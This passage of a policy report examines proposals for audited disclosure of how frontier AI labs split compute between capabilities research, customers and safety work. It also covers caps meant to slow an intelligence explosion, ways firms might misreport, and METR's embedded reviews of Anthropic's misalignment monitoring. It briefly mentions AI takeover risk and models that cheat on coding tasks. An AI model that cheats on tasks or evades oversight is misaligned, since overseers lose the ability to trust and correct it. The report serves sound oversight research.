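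Bills before Congress would go further. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential reports on "catastrophic risks arising from internal use of its frontier models". Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. Another bill would require incident reports about internal models that can greatly speed up AI research. As IFP describes them, neither bill would require a company to report its compute split.

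A federal law could also limit what states may require. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. But a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### A proposal to log, classify and publish

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" AI development, or deliberately slow the most advanced work. The letter left open how to slow development. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies publish audited compute splits and then move chips away from the research that makes models more capable.

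Each company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets, while those for inference would include the model, the number of tokens and usually a transcript. In one invented entry, a training script uses 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, or 1,000 chips for four days. When an AI agent starts an experiment, the log would link the experiment to the agent, so an auditor could add up the compute used by agents and their experiments, which outsiders can't do now.

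The company would then convert all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI systems and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen divide R&D into two parts. Capabilities R&D is any work that helps make models more capable, including the internal inference that supports it. Non-capabilities R&D does little to make models more capable and includes some safety research. Idle chips, including racks not yet in use, are a separate category.

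The company might publish the shares every two weeks. It would also publish its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimate of its error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor would check the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial filings or a new regulation with stronger penalties.

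The table shows their example disclosure and a second version after the company has moved chips away from capabilities R&D. The second version comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the proposal's blog edition. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, not used in training | 19% | 51% |
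| Serving customers, later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The two kinds of R&D add up to 68% before the change, which is within the range of estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How moving chips to customers slows research

In the example, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, counting the customer requests that are later used in training. If the company has a million chips, capabilities researchers lose about 450,000, and the number serving customers rises from 210,000 to 520,000. The company can keep all its chips running and earn money from those that would otherwise have run experiments, but it trains new models more slowly.

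A percentage cap still allows research to grow with the fleet. If the fleet triples every year, 20% of it provides as much compute as 66% did about 13 months earlier. If it quadruples, the gap is about ten months. A lab couldn't get around the cap by replacing experiments with research agents, because the agents' compute counts toward capabilities R&D too. Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost compute.

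Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", extremely fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by roughly a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

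Customers would have to want 2.5 times as much computing. The company could cut prices or raise usage limits, but the reports of spare servers in late 2026 suggest that demand has limits. Foreign competition could also make the cap hard to keep. *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Larsen and Dean's proposal, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models.

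Customers might sometimes be the right group to give up chips, according to an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In the model, a regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers lose. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays better models for customers. If those models are valuable enough, taking the chips from customers hurts them less overall. If they are less valuable than that, the regulator should take chips from capability research as well.

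In Gan's baseline, taking chips from customers for early safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. These starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results don't measure how dangerous AI is. But they show that giving customers more chips isn't the only way to make development safer, and that the best source of chips depends on what safety researchers can do with them.

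### Jobs that are hard to classify

Much research makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, training a model not to cheat on coding tasks makes it safer and better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities R&D, which would make it harder for a company to pass off product development as safety research. But under a cap, safety researchers whose work has commercial uses would have to compete with everyone else for the remaining chips.

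The random sample of projects would help catch mistakes. If 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time, assuming independent draws. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognize the mislabelling from the company's own description of the project.

The AI Futures Project plan would avoid much of this classification by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. Companies would have to give, for example, 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research. A company that used the safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers who had to publish their code might avoid testing the company's real systems, which would make their findings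 less useful. The plan would therefore start with a safety share of around 5% and allow some exceptions to publication.

Customer data raises a different problem, because a conversation can become training data long after the chips produced it. Dean and Larsen would have companies mark the requests that supply training data in the log and count them toward capabilities. A company that selected the data months later would have to correct its earlier disclosures. This would count toward capabilities some of the chips Meta used to offer Muse Spark 1.2 in return for users' data. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. That rule is simpler, but companies would lose a way to improve their products.

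Some business customers don't let the AI company keep their text, an arrangement called zero data retention. For these requests, the log would contain the account, model and number of tokens, but no transcript. An auditor could check that the customer exists and pays its bills, but couldn't read old requests to see what they were for. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, since operators can erase the systems' memories afterwards. A customer might still object to an outside auditor's system reading its text.

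When a company uses several types of chip, the split can depend on how the chips are counted, even if everyone agrees which jobs are research and which serve customers. Suppose a company uses 400,000 Trainium2 chips for research and 100,000 GB200s for customers. Research gets 80% of the chips but only 51% of the H100-equivalents, at the conversion ratios Epoch AI uses. Ratios that gave more weight to memory speed would produce a different percentage. Publishing the ratios would at least let outsiders see when a company had changed its method.

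### What an audit could establish

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their system could reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this is a forecast, since companies have not yet built the system.

If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, a lab reporting 15% for capabilities could be using 21%. In a fleet of a million H100s, the difference is 60,000 chips, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. An error this large would matter a great deal to a regulator enforcing a 15% cap, though hardly at all to someone asking whether research gets a third or two-thirds of the chips.

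An auditor has to check that the chips it can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company isn't using hidden chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats both checks as essential. A million visible chips provide 336 million chip-hours in two weeks, so if the logged jobs and idle time add up to 310 million, the company has to explain the other 26 million. Records of leases, purchases and power use could help the auditor find hidden chips.

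Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development depends on these checks. For example, to verify Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, an auditor would need to know that the model wasn't doing such research on unmonitored chips. Lifland also warns that delaying only large training runs could create a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods and progress jumps when the runs resume.

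A cap on AI R&D compute could be combined with a required wait, meaning a rule that research agents must be several months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as longer waits, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect in the long term.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute as things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. A LessWrong post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objects that the shares of compute used for training and inference provide little evidence that a developer is following the rules, and calls for evidence about individual jobs instead.

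This is a good objection to relying on the published percentages alone, but it applies less to Dean and Larsen's audit, because the auditor would have records of individual jobs. The post also considers the hardest case, two hostile governments checking each other. For American companies, the AI Futures Project thinks severe penalties and interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify the customers' share, though it would still prefer auditors inside the companies.

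### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in October it gave six METR staff company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for AI legislation and noted that a White House accord had recommended similar steps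 for the whole industry.

Evaluators with this access can read a team's internal discussions and ask why it ran a job, which would help with the hard cases. But six people can't examine every job run on a million chips. To verify a compute split, they would need records like the ones Dean and Larsen propose.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can learn from private information. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, used non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

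For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

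Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept its conclusions.

In November, METR published two assessments based on much more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low in mid-July, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

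The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

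METR saw more in November than in October, but the public couldn't check much of what it saw. The same could happen with compute if an evaluator reported that a company's stated split was accurate but wasn't allowed to publish the supporting records.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

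METR's critical reviews are evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, but they don't remove these problems. The comparison with banks is also weak while the arrangement is voluntary, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. A law requiring embedded evaluators could prevent AI companies from dismissing them. The law would also need rules about who can serve as an evaluator, how long they stay and who pays them, to deal with conflicts of interest.

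### Trade secrets, cost and honest reporting

A compute split can be commercially sensitive. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in a company's research share that it had started a major project, and large buyers might worry if customers' share fell. IFP considers such concerns manageable. It argues that leading companies already understand most of the general science behind one another's models, and that the public's interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial concerns. It makes an exception for some new breakthroughs.

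Percentages also reveal much less than code or training methods. A company could keep its detailed logs for the auditor and publish only the totals. Publishing the totals a few months late would protect the company further, but outsiders would learn about a shift toward research too late to respond.

IFP wants companies to publish their splits but opposes requiring it by law, and would reserve legal mandates for information about risk management. Dean and Larsen want legally binding disclosure as soon as possible. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the split is evidence of risk. If moving chips into automated research can make a company's models dangerous much sooner, its compute split is as relevant as its safety framework. The split is a weaker warning sign, and the case for a mandate is weaker, if the danger depends mainly on what the models can do and how well the company controls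 them.

Cost seems a smaller obstacle, at least for reporting. OpenAI could measure how its GPU allocation changed in the week after it restricted work on Astra, so it must keep some records by project. Companies would still have to connect records from different clouds, classify jobs and pay auditors. If AI systems doing the classification used 1,000 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $17.5 million. Anthropic spends more than that on compute in an average day. The main expense would come from moving chips away from research, if the company believes they are worth more there.

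It is hard to give companies a reason to report honestly. The AI Futures Project expects few companies to disclose their splits voluntarily, because doing so isn't in their competitive interest. Under a cap on research computing, a company would benefit from understating how much it uses. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie, that employees could hide work from executives, and that a company could meet the target while defeating its purpose.

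Legal liability would help, because a chief executive who could be penalized for a false report has a reason to check it before publication. Whistleblowers could also help. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. While disclosure is voluntary, a misleading report of the compute split might meet neither condition. A legal duty to report the split accurately would therefore also strengthen protection for the employees best placed to expose a false report.

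Competitors also have reason to want accurate reports, because a lab that cuts its research currently can't tell whether a competitor that promises to slow down has done so. Larsen and Dean argue that verified disclosures would make such promises credible and could lead other companies to follow.
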